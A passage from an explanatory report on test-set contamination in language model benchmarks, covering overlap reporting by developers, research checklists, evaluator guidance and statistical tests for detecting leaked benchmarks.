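Alibaba also filtered its training data with a second condition, which reduces false alarms. It discarded a training text only if the longest sequence of tokens the text shared with a test item, in the same order but possibly with gaps, had at least 13 tokens and made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two. A long document with one stock phrase in common with a test item would stay in the training data.

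The standard for passing was low. OpenAI and Alibaba passed without covering every public benchmark they had used, although the paper argues that developers should report overlap whenever they report a score. Counting a filter as zero overlap is also generous, since a bug had caused GPT-3's filter to fail. The team chose not to judge the quality of anyone's method because it found the methods "inconsistent, opaque, and often not comprehensive". The nine models that passed are therefore best read as having some useful information about overlap, and fewer may have a reliable measurement.

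### Why the proposal speaks of "overlap"

Zhang and colleagues avoid the word "contamination" because overlap is not necessarily bad. They care about how well a model generalizes, meaning how well it handles questions unlike those it has seen. An overlap figure helps readers interpret a score with that in mind.

They illustrate this with The Pile, a large public text collection that EleutherAI assembled for training models. They searched it for n-grams from a range of test sets and sorted examples of the matches by type:

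| Type of overlap | Test set | Matching text |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked question | MATH | The sum 2 − 4 + 6 − 8 + 10 − 12 + 14 |
| Leaked question | MMLU | A statement about normal subgroups in algebra |
| Quotation | NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | The narrator's remark about "the three happiest years of my life" |
| Quotation | CivilComments (online comments) | A news report on the removal of Confederate statues in Baltimore |
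| Common phrase | LSAT | "could be a complete and accurate list of" |
| Common phrase | HumanEval | A list matching the words "zero" to "nine" with their digits |
| Long name | EntityDataImputation (filling in missing product data) | The full name of a Nikon camera lens |

People usually use "leak" to mean only the first type. A model that has read a novel has not necessarily seen the questions about it, and a match on a lens name is almost no evidence about a model's score.

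Harmless-looking matches can still be informative. The LSAT phrase is a standard way to begin a question, so its presence suggests that the training data contains LSAT or similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this kind of training distorts comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that overlap measures could eventually cover similar tasks and subjects as well as matching text.

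The drawback of a neutral term is that readers must interpret the overlap themselves. Suppose one developer reports 10% overlap, made up entirely of stock phrases, and another reports 2%, made up entirely of questions with their answers. The second figure is more worrying, but a reader who sees only the percentages would worry more about the first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single statistic cannot capture these differences and call for more detailed measures.

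### A shared protocol that few developers used

Before settling on the simpler demand that developers report overlap in their own way, the team had tried to get them to use one method. Its protocol lets a company keep its training data private:

1. Outside researchers publish the test sets and a script that measures overlap.
2. The developer runs the script on its training data, which produces overlap scores for each test item.
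3. The researchers combine these into a figure for each test set and publish it.

Scanning the training data takes the most computation because the data often fills several terabytes. Dividing the work this way lets the researchers try different summaries without asking the developer to repeat the scan.

The script looks for 13-grams and calculates three measures. Binary overlap is 1 if the item has any match and 0 otherwise. The other two are

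Jaccard overlap = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the item

token overlap = tokens inside a matching n-gram ÷ all tokens in the item

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the three overlap metrics on the sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics". They use 3-grams to keep the example short, and suppose that "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how" also occur in the training data. The sentence has 12 words and 10 3-grams. Its Jaccard overlap is 3/10, or 30%. The matches cover seven words, so the token overlap is 7/12, or 58%. The binary overlap is 1, or 100%.

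The script measures overlap in the question and the reference answer separately. An item has "possible" overlap if anything in either part matches, and "likely" overlap if at least 80% of the tokens in both parts match. Measuring the answer separately improves on checks that ignore it, as OpenAI's generally did for GPT-4.

The companies Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted the protocol. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives to be transparent. In their survey, they found that Writer had published results from the script, Meta had published figures from a different method, and Cohere's model was among those with no published analysis.

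Almost all of the companies the team dealt with would share scores for individual items, but not the matching text or anything that identified the items. One would share the matching n-grams, so the team could calculate new measures without that company's help. Another ran only an early version that recorded whether each item had a match, and the team could not get that company to run the later one.

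Removing the item identifiers protects the training data, but it also prevents outsiders from matching the overlap scores with the model's answers, so they cannot calculate its accuracy on the clean subset. They can estimate how much of a test leaked, but only the developer can say how much that raised the score.

### Objections to self-reported overlap

Without a shared method, the published figures are not comparable between companies, as Zhang and colleagues accept, and a careful developer can even be put at a disadvantage. Meta followed the advice of Singh and colleagues and chose the threshold for each benchmark that gave the largest significant estimate of score inflation. A company that picks a more lenient rule will appear to have less contamination, even if its training data contains just as much of the test.

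Text matching also misses reworded and translated test items, so even an honest developer's figure may be too low. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained on* (Liu et al., 2025) presents training sets designed to make a model complete a chosen text word for word, even though n-gram checks with any reasonable value of *n* do not find that text in the data. A developer could in principle use this method to teach a model a test and truthfully report no n-gram overlap.

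Zhang and colleagues answer that imperfect checks of the training data are still far better than tests of a model's outputs alone. This is reasonable if the developer is honest, because searching the training data can find leaks that never show up in the model's outputs. It is less convincing if the developer has a reason to hide leaks.

The developer chooses the method, runs the check and publishes the result, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the check. Zhang and colleagues suggest canary strings, black-box tests and new or private test sets as cross-checks. If a developer reported no overlap and its model then reproduced the benchmark's text, the report would be wrong. But a clean result on these cross-checks would not confirm the developer's figure. An independent auditor with access to the training data could confirm it, but the proposal does not call for one.

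Training data is also hard to define, because developers train in several stages with different datasets. OpenAI checked only the pretraining data for GPT-4, while Alibaba checked data from the later stages too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some companies do not keep full records of their training data, even internally.

Finally, training data is commercially valuable and legally sensitive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) observes that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing what they trained on. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Overlap statistics reveal much less than the data itself, but they might still give a copyright owner's lawyers a hint about where to look. For example, Writer found overlap with NarrativeQA, which includes questions about books, and with a test built from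 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

### No passes in the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies since 2023 on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues added a question on whether a developer measures and publishes the overlap between its training data and the tests of its model's capabilities, citing the Stanford proposal as a reason. Three people worked on both the proposal and the 2025 edition, so the new question is not an independent endorsement.

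None of the 13 companies earned the point for train-test overlap, although 12 of them had published results on their models' capabilities. IBM missed it despite scoring 95 out of 100, the highest total in the index's history, and earning every point for openness about its data and computing resources. IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs earned the other three points on capabilities. Both had published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat their evaluations.

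Four of the companies had passed the earlier survey with older models. OpenAI passed with GPT-4 but failed with o3, and Meta passed with Llama 3.1 but failed with Llama 4. Alibaba and Writer also failed with newer models. Apple, the fifth company that had passed by publishing statistics, declined to take part in the index.

The two assessments are not directly comparable, so the apparent decline in disclosure may not be real. The survey accepted partial coverage, while Wan and colleagues, who say that no company "adequately" disclosed its overlap, may have applied a stricter standard. They also relied on public information for six companies that did not submit a report, including Alibaba, and could have missed something. The index excludes non-profit developers, so it does not cover EleutherAI or Ai2, which had earned a pass for their open training data.

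No company passed, and an oversight is unlikely to explain this. Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores and gave it a week to respond, with further discussion afterwards. On average, the companies clarified or corrected 19 answers, which raised their totals by almost 10 points. A week is too short to plan and run a search of terabytes of data, but a company that already had overlap figures could have sent them.

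The index also shows weakening interest in transparency generally. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although new questions and stricter rules may explain part of the fall. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper on the 2025 edition in 2026, but no newer edition appears to have come out.

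### What developers disclose in 2026

Anthropic's recent documents show how a developer can address contamination without letting others inspect its training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which covers the models' abilities and risks, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Outsiders cannot use this description to search the data for test items.

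According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, Anthropic filtered benchmark material, including images, out of the training data. It compared images using digital fingerprints that stay similar after small changes. Some leakage was still inevitable, because public benchmarks draw on widely copied sources such as open-source code and university exams. Anthropic then chose how to handle contamination for each benchmark, depending partly on whether it could create new, equally difficult versions of the questions.

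For SWE-bench, Anthropic used a Claude model to compare each software fix the tested model wrote with the official fix and score it for memorization from 0 to 1. This method can catch a leaked solution that a text search of the training data missed, and it directly addresses whether memorization affected the result. But a simple bug may have only one sensible fix, so similar fixes are not always a sign of memorization. The method also doesn't measure how much of the benchmark was in the training data, and the company is again assessing itself, this time with its own model.

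OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, also relied on what the models wrote, so it was no substitute for an overlap figure.

The other way to meet the Stanford demand is to release the training data, which developers of prominent models rarely do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Most "open" models offer only downloadable weights. Mozilla mentions an exception, a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

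## What conference and research checklists ask of authors

Researchers who test somebody else's model cannot report its train-test overlap, and what they must disclose depends largely on where they publish. The main NLP conferences, including ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, share a peer review service called ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Everyone who submits a paper to ARR must complete its Responsible NLP Research checklist. Sainz and colleagues asked in 2023 for peer review to deal with contamination, but as of May 2026 the checklist had no question about it.

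### The nearest questions

The checklist has 18 detailed questions in five groups: limitations and risks, data and other research materials, experiments, human participants, and AI assistants. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable. Judging by the guidance that ACL Rolling Review publishes with the checklist, three questions come closest to contamination:

| Question | What authors report | What they need not report |
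|---|---|---|
| A1 | Limitations, including strong assumptions behind the results | Whether they assume that the test items were new to the model |
| B6 | The number of examples and the training, development and test splits | Whether the model's developer trained on the test split |
| C2 | The experimental setup, including which data they used to choose settings | Which data the model's developer used |

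An author who tests a closed model on a public benchmark could answer yes to all three without mentioning contamination. B6 only requires a description of the dataset, which helps readers judge whether a small difference in scores is significant. The guidance for C2 tells authors not to tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on held-out data, except in special circumstances. This rules out one way of fitting a system to the test, but an author who uses a finished model may have tuned little more than the prompt.

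Checklist items B6 and C2 suit experiments in which one team controls both the training and test data. Such experiments were more common between 2019 and 2021, when the checklist's main sources appeared. ARR updated the checklist for October 2024, well after ChatGPT had changed how researchers work.

A1 is the most natural place to discuss contamination, because authors should name their strong assumptions there and consider what would follow if these were false. The guidance gives examples such as noise-free data but does not mention unseen test items, so authors have to think of contamination themselves.

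### What happens to the answers

Authors who answer yes must say where in the paper the information is, and those who answer no must explain why or supply the missing information. A justified "no" is not grounds for rejection, for example when authors explain that they could not find a dataset's license. But ARR can desk-reject a paper (reject it without a full review) if the authors systematically leave out these details or give misleading answers. Since December 2024, egregious cases have included answering yes to every question, even those that do not apply.

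ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that each accepted paper's completed checklist would be published as an appendix at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences. ACL Rolling Review hoped that this would make authors think more carefully.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, used these appendices to study how authors fill in the form. They collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, about 45% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or had at most ten words, though a short explanation can be adequate. Contradictory answers are harder to excuse. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors answered no to a general question and yes to one that depended on it. For instance, some denied using or creating any data, code or models and then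 confirmed that they had documented them. The paper's abstract puts such contradictions at 6%, which does not match these counts.

A "yes" on a checklist is not always reliable. Some authors said they had discussed the risks of their work but pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details. Over half did not claim to have discussed risks, while questions about experiments received far more yes answers. A question about contamination would probably get answers similar to those on risks, because authors would have to consider what might be wrong rather than look up a number.

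It is unclear how much the prospect of publication affected these answers. Jinnath and Zhao believe that authors knew about it when they submitted. But ARR announced it on June 11, 2025, to authors planning to commit papers to the conference, a step that follows review, so some may have completed the form before they knew.

Authors also took shortcuts with an older checklist. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analyzed checklist responses for 10,405 submissions to four conferences. According to Jinnath and Zhao, some authors gave the same answer to every question, and papers with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because better papers report more, but the pattern still gives authors a reason to answer yes.

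### What ARR tells reviewers

As of April 2026, ACL Rolling Review's guidelines told reviewers to request a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claim, because test contamination and the general lack of information about such models can make the comparison meaningless.

This rule protects authors who avoid closed models, as Jacovi and colleagues advised them to do in some cases. It does not tell reviewers what to do when authors base their claims on a closed model's score. The guidelines also list 17 common problems in NLP papers, and none of them is contamination. A reviewer could still raise it under another heading, such as an unmotivated choice of benchmarks or "reliance on a bad precedent". The second would apply to authors who defend their use of a leaked benchmark by saying that earlier papers used it.

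Reviewers must not put confidential material into services that may retain and use it, including some popular chatbots. This helps protect unpublished test data in submissions. The checklist has no matching question for authors, who can leak test data the same way. Authors must disclose their use of AI assistants, but not whether the providers may train on what they typed.

### A checklist for benchmark creators

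Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, address contamination directly. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences and drew up a checklist for people who create new ones. It has three items on contamination:

- Develop tests that detect contamination, and apply them to the benchmark.
- Keep some items unpublished, so that there is still clean data for later evaluations.
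- Investigate whether the source material, or anything similar, occurs in common training data.

The third item covers leaks through source material, as with SWE-bench Verified.

The review's questionnaire did not cover contamination, so the review did not count how many benchmark papers deal with it. It does show that many benchmarks are at risk, since 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources (a benchmark can be in both groups). For programming, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 572 code benchmarks, of which 82.5% did not address contamination.

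Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K. The benchmark's creators wrote the problems from scratch, which avoids the risks of reused data, but Bean and colleagues would add a canary string and a set of unpublished problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, so contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores.

They recommend that benchmark creators publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skip. This resembles ARR's system but is voluntary and does not cover the much larger number of researchers who only use existing benchmarks.

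### A catalogue of questionable practices

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can make results misleading or hard to reproduce. Ten are forms of contamination, and the paper marks each as plausibly accidental or not. The last column below adds what an author testing a closed model could say about each practice.

| Practice | Plausibly accidental? | Could the author rule it out? |
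|---|---|---|
| Training on the test set | Yes | No |
| Putting test data into the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving answers in a database the model can search | Yes | Yes, if the author built the database |
| Training on reworded test items | No | No |
| Training on text from a contaminated model | Yes | No |
| Obtaining private test labels | No | Only for the author's own team |
| Training on test items from users' prompts | Yes | No, but the author knows what the team sent |
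| Adjusting settings after seeing test results | Yes | Yes, for the author's own settings |
| Reusing settings or designs that others fitted to the test | Yes | Rarely |
| Having near-identical items in training and test data | Yes | No |

Only one row, on adjusting settings after seeing test results, clearly matches ARR's question C2. Authors could give at least some useful information about several other rows. Eight of the ten practices can happen by accident, so asking about them need not imply an accusation.

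Leech and colleagues recommend private benchmarks as a defence against contamination, but they also list closed evaluation data among the practices that make results hard to reproduce. They do not estimate how common any of the 44 practices they describe is, and say only that these exist and can distort results.

### Official guidance for evaluators

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance for organizations that run automated benchmark tests on AI systems. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary, and the public could comment until March 31. The centre that drafted them has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current role.

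In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, built on the draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells outside evaluators to consider the risk of contamination when they choose a benchmark. It warns that a model may score higher if it trained on a benchmark's contents or just on its format, so the advice also covers some benchmaxxing. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk. The document does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no advice on what to do with a score that may be inflated.

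Canada's AI Safety Institute gives more detailed guidance in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of ISED, the Canadian innovation ministry. The guidance makes openness the default. Evaluators should describe the purpose, the method, the exact model and its settings, the uncertainty of the results and any conflicts of interest. They should also say when the dataset was created, which helps readers judge whether the model could have been trained on it.

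The Canadian guidance makes an exception for test data that might leak. It recommends withholding part of each benchmark and using that part as a control:

estimated inflation = score on released items − score on withheld items

A random split makes the two groups about equally difficult, but they also have to be large. Suppose a model gets 83 of 100 released items right and 75 of 100 withheld ones. The gap is 8 points, but its margin of error is

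1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points either way, so chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 items in each group, the margin would be under 4 points and the same gap would be convincing.

ISED also says that developers can use the published part of a benchmark to generate similar practice questions, which helps them prepare for the rest. It therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the data to reduce this risk substantially, though the right amount is still under debate. It considers impartial outside bodies, including the network's own members, well suited to keeping the data.

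NIST has also begun to run tests of this kind. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that process both images and text. Blind tests do not rely on disclosures by authors or developers, but a single programme can cover only a small share of the benchmarks researchers use. Blind tests also do not rule out acquired contamination, which NIST classes as "solution contamination".

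### The case for a mandatory question

The main objection to adding a contamination question to ARR's checklist is that authors who use closed models could only answer "unknown". If hundreds of papers contained the same sentence about undisclosed training data, reviewers would learn little about any of them. Leech and colleagues argue more generally that however much authors disclose, readers usually cannot separate memorization from real ability if the developer hides the training data. Jinnath and Zhao's results also suggest that many authors would put little effort into their answers.

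The objection is weaker than it seems because ARR's questions are about what a paper includes. If a question read, "Did you discuss whether the models could have seen the test data?", an author could truthfully answer yes after explaining that the developer does not disclose its training data. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an honest entry, and under ARR's rules a justified "no" would not be grounds for rejection. Readers would also learn from the answer that a zero-shot claim rests on an assumption nobody has checked.

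A more useful question would concentrate on what authors do know:

- whether they used a service that may train on their inputs
- when the test items and answers went online, and when the developer released the model
- whether the model could search the web during the test
- whether the examples in the prompt came from the test set

These answers would differ from paper to paper, so a stock sentence could not cover them. They would also reveal the indirect leaks that Balloccu and colleagues had to infer from researchers' papers.

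There is little evidence that such a question would change how researchers work. Two reporting checklists for language model studies in medicine appeared in 2024. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared 124 radiology studies published before the first checklist with 122 published afterwards. The share that gave the exact model version barely changed, from 27% to 29%, and the share that gave full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. This is a weak test of checklists, because the later studies came out within about five months and their authors may have finished the work before the checklist existed. The result also may not apply to ARR's form, which is compulsory.

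A question about authors' own conduct still seems worth adding, since it would take a few minutes to answer and would remind authors of leaks they can prevent. A question only about the developer's training data would be easier to answer with boilerplate.

ARR would also have to tell reviewers how to treat the answers. Its guidelines already warn them not to use an acknowledged limitation as a reason to reject a paper. Without similar protection, authors who admit that their test data may have leaked could do worse in review than authors who never checked.

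## What an outside test can prove about a closed model

Authors who use a closed model cannot search its training data, but they can test its behaviour for signs that the data included a benchmark. Most such tests give clues of uncertain value. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ordering test, which has a stronger statistical basis because its false alarm rate is known.

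### The ordering test

The items in a benchmark file usually appear in an arbitrary order. Statisticians call items exchangeable if every order was equally likely. If the items are exchangeable, a model that was not trained on the file should, on average, assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. A model that trained on several copies may have learned the order of the items, because pretraining teaches it to predict the next token even across the boundary between questions.

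The simplest version has three steps:

1. Join the items in their published order and calculate the probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items many times and calculate the probability of each shuffled text.
3. Calculate the p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

Suppose a tester makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns each one a lower probability than the published order. Then *p* = (1 + 0) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.01. For a model that was not trained on the file, the published order is one of 100 random orders, so it has a 1% chance of ranking first. If four shuffles had been at least as likely as the published order, *p* would be 0.05. (The paper counts only shuffles that are strictly more likely, which matters only if there are ties.) The p-value is the chance that a clean model would give a result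 at least this extreme, not the probability that the model is clean.

Few other tests offer this guarantee. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual tests cannot prove to a third party that a model trained on a given text. Nobody knows how often these tests would flag a model that had not trained on the text, because finding out would require retraining a large model without it, which is impractical. The ordering test avoids the problem because the shuffled files show what to expect from a clean model.

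The simple version needs a lot of computation. With *m* shuffles, *p* can never be lower than 1 ÷ (*m* + 1), so a p-value of one in a million takes about a million shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to divide the file into blocks of neighbouring items, shuffle the items within each block, and calculate

difference = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

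A standard t-test then checks whether the average difference across the blocks is significantly above zero. About 25 shuffles per block are enough, but the guarantee on false alarms is now approximate.

To check the method, the team trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and mixed in ten test sets. These are six of the results:

| Test set | Copies in training data | *p*, whole file shuffled | *p*, block version |
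|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| OpenBookQA | 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| MNLI | 10 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| PIQA | 50 | 0.01 | about 10⁻³⁸ or less |

Both versions of the test detected every test set with at least 10 copies in the training data and missed all three with a single copy. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four copies.

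### What the ordering test needs and leaves open

The test depends on four conditions, and the first rules out many closed models:

- **Output probabilities.** The "black box" in the paper's title hides the weights and training data, but the tester must still be able to get the probability of a chosen text. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, could not run the test on GPT-4 or Claude 3 for this reason. In November 2026, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) still observed in *Uncovering the Tells* that the APIs of leading models offer little or no such information.
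- **An arbitrary order.** If a file numbers its items or groups similar ones together, even a clean model may prefer the published order. Benchmark creators can prevent this by shuffling the file once before they publish it and saying that they did.
- **The same order in training.** The test will probably miss a leak if the developer's copy lists the items in a different order or consists of questions scattered across many web pages.
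- **Enough copies.** A single copy left no detectable trace in the experiment above.

A positive result applies to the file as a whole and does not identify the leaked items or show how much they raised the score. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues described earlier, ten copies of a test set hardly helped small models solve its problems. The ordering test detected ten copies with near certainty in a somewhat larger model, so it can probably find leaks that had little effect on the score.

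Oren and colleagues also tried the test on four models with public weights, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Across seven of the eight benchmarks, the only significant result was for Mistral on the easier part of ARC (*p* = 0.001). Even this was borderline, because a standard correction for about 30 combinations of model and benchmark lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0017.

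MMLU, the eighth benchmark, consists of 57 files. The test flagged 14 of them for one of two models that could not have trained on MMLU. This suggested that the items in those files were not in arbitrary order, so the team excluded them. The remaining files gave combined p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral. The team regards these results as only suggestive, because choosing the files this way breaks the test's guarantee.

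### Completing a test item

A completion test needs only the model's text output. The tester gives the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it writes the rest. *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* used a related method, asking ChatGPT to generate a dataset's first lines. The audit of base models in the next section also relies on continuations.

Several teams found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) gave them random or incorrect rewards. The same training seldom helped other models, such as Llama. Completion tests have helped to explain the difference. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the benchmarks in pretraining, so conclusions based on its scores may be unreliable. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark,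 Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems. On problems published after its training, the figure was close to zero.

A model can also complete an item correctly because the ending is easy to guess. Anand (2026) measured this with seven models in *How Much Is Left Matters*. A common rule flags an item as memorized if the model's continuation scores at least 0.75 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this rule flagged 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left to complete, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25.

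Problems from the 2026 AIME competition were a useful control because they were newer than all seven models. Given the first 80% of the words, the models reproduced the rest exactly for 6.2% of these problems. At that rate, a clean model would produce about 31 false alarms on a 500-item benchmark. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left at that point. Given 60% of the words or fewer, the models reproduced none of the endings exactly.

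Anand recommends giving the model at most 60% of an item, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and running the same test on new problems and other model families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still stood out in such a comparison. It closely completed 11.4% of the MATH-500 problems in cases where models from other families generally could not, while models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family reached at most 1.6%.

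Contaminated models can also pass. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that completed 54.6% of the problems. The new model completed only 2.6%. It may have lost the ability to reproduce the problems while keeping some of the benefit of having seen them, but Anand did not measure this.

### Unusually high token probabilities

Pretraining raises the probabilities a model assigns to its training text, so several methods check for test items with unusually high probabilities. One of the best known, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens in an item, for example the bottom 20%. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities.

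These tests also need output probabilities, and they easily confuse familiar text with simple text. They can flag a new sentence as memorized because it is plain and full of common phrases, or miss a test item the model has seen because it uses technical language. The tester therefore needs a threshold, and setting a good one requires similar items that the model certainly has not seen.

### Comparing scores with ConStat

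*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) looks for the effect of contamination instead of traces of the training data. It defines contamination as a benchmark score that is artificially high and does not carry over to similar questions. The method needs only scores, so it works with any closed model.

First, the tester chooses a reference set of similar questions and runs a group of reference models on both sets. The paper uses 20 models from well-known developers. A curve fitted to their results converts a score on the reference set into an expected score on the benchmark, which corrects for one set being harder. Then

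inflation estimate = actual benchmark score − score expected from the reference set

In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference set. The curve shows that models at that level usually get 37% on the benchmark, but this model gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. ConStat repeats the calculation on random resamples of the questions and reference models to test whether chance could explain the gap.

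What the gap means depends on the reference set:

| Reference set | What a large gap suggests |
|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | The model relies on the exact wording |
| New questions of the same kind | Its advantage is limited to the benchmark's own items |
| Another benchmark for the same skill | Its advantage is limited to this benchmark, perhaps for harmless reasons |

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models they had deliberately tuned on benchmark questions or reworded versions of them. It detected 89% of the models that should have relied on exact wording, and 98% of those whose advantage should have been limited to the benchmark's own items. The best older tests detected 85% and 71%, even with thresholds set using items known to be clean, which an outside tester would not normally have. Dekoninck and colleagues also reported high levels of contamination in several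 popular models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

This does not contradict the ordering test's mostly negative results for Mistral 7B, because the two tests measure different things. ConStat would also flag a model that owed its score to benchmaxxing, and it would pass a model that had trained on the items but gained nothing from them. Its estimate of inflation is relative to the reference models, so if many of them are contaminated too, the expected score will be too high and the estimate too low.

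### How well the tests work

Each of these tests depends on an assumption about how training affects a model. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers and found eight such assumptions. Six can fail, according to earlier research and the team's own experiments. For example, a model does not always memorize a text it has seen, and exchangeability may not hold for programming and reasoning benchmarks.

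The team then tested three assumptions on models whose training data was known, comparing items the models had trained on with held-out items from the same sources. It measured the results by AUC, where 50% is no better than guessing. AUC is the chance that a test rates a random seen item as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one.

On pretraining data, the average AUC for each source in the main results was between 49% and 53%. On data used for tuning, the results varied widely, and one probability test reached 99.4% on a medical dataset. When the seen and unseen items came from different fields, the probability test mostly picked up that difference. A test can therefore look accurate in a paper simply because the "unseen" texts were newer or on other subjects.

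Samuel and colleagues compared five contamination tests, including Min-K%, a completion test and the ordering test, on four models and eight datasets. If the tests all detected contamination, their results should have agreed, but the strongest correlation between any two was 0.32. According to the team, OpenAI's own check had found overlap of more than 20% in DROP, yet no test that could run on GPT-4 detected a problem with that dataset.

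One of the five was a quiz in which the model had to pick the original test item from four versions, three of them reworded with synonyms. GPT-4 chose correctly 57% to 83% of the time, depending on the dataset. The team suspected that GPT-4 was recognizing awkward synonyms rather than remembering the items.

The team also tuned Llama 2 70B on known shares of six benchmarks, replacing the original answers with step-by-step solutions. None of the five tests tracked how much of each benchmark the model had seen. After the model trained on the whole MMLU test set, the ordering test gave *p* = 0.81. This was a hard case for the ordering test because the model saw the items for only three rounds, in groups of four, and the team used only 100 items per dataset to save computation.

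Tuning a model on test items may leave different traces from an accidental leak in pretraining. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, avoided this mismatch by using MathCONTA, a set of 100 math problems. Half came from OpenWebMath, a public collection of web pages on which all four tested models had trained, and half were new. Mathis tuned six types of contamination test on 70 of the problems, then used them to classify the other 30 as seen or new for each model. The best was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and none was significantly better than chance. Combining them by majority vote did not help.

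With only 30 problems, the study could have missed a test that detects contamination weakly, but not one accurate enough to judge individual problems. The models solved 28% of the problems they had seen and 20% of the new ones, and this difference was not significant either.

MathCONTA did not include the ordering test, which judges whole datasets. Pooling many items can reveal a pattern that is too weak to see in any one of them. Lau and colleagues pool items using only a model's text output. They have the model predict selected words of a document, first from that document alone and then with similar documents from the same dataset added. The added documents usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text but tend to disrupt the recall of memorized text.

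On 11 open base models, this method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 95%. But most of the unseen datasets were newer than the models, so differences in style or subject may have contributed to this result. The team also tried the method on commercial models, using up to 3,200 queries per evaluation, but describes those results as mainly exploratory.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

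Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Since the model does not learn to predict a given text, it may not assign unusually high probabilities to the tokens of a test item used this way.

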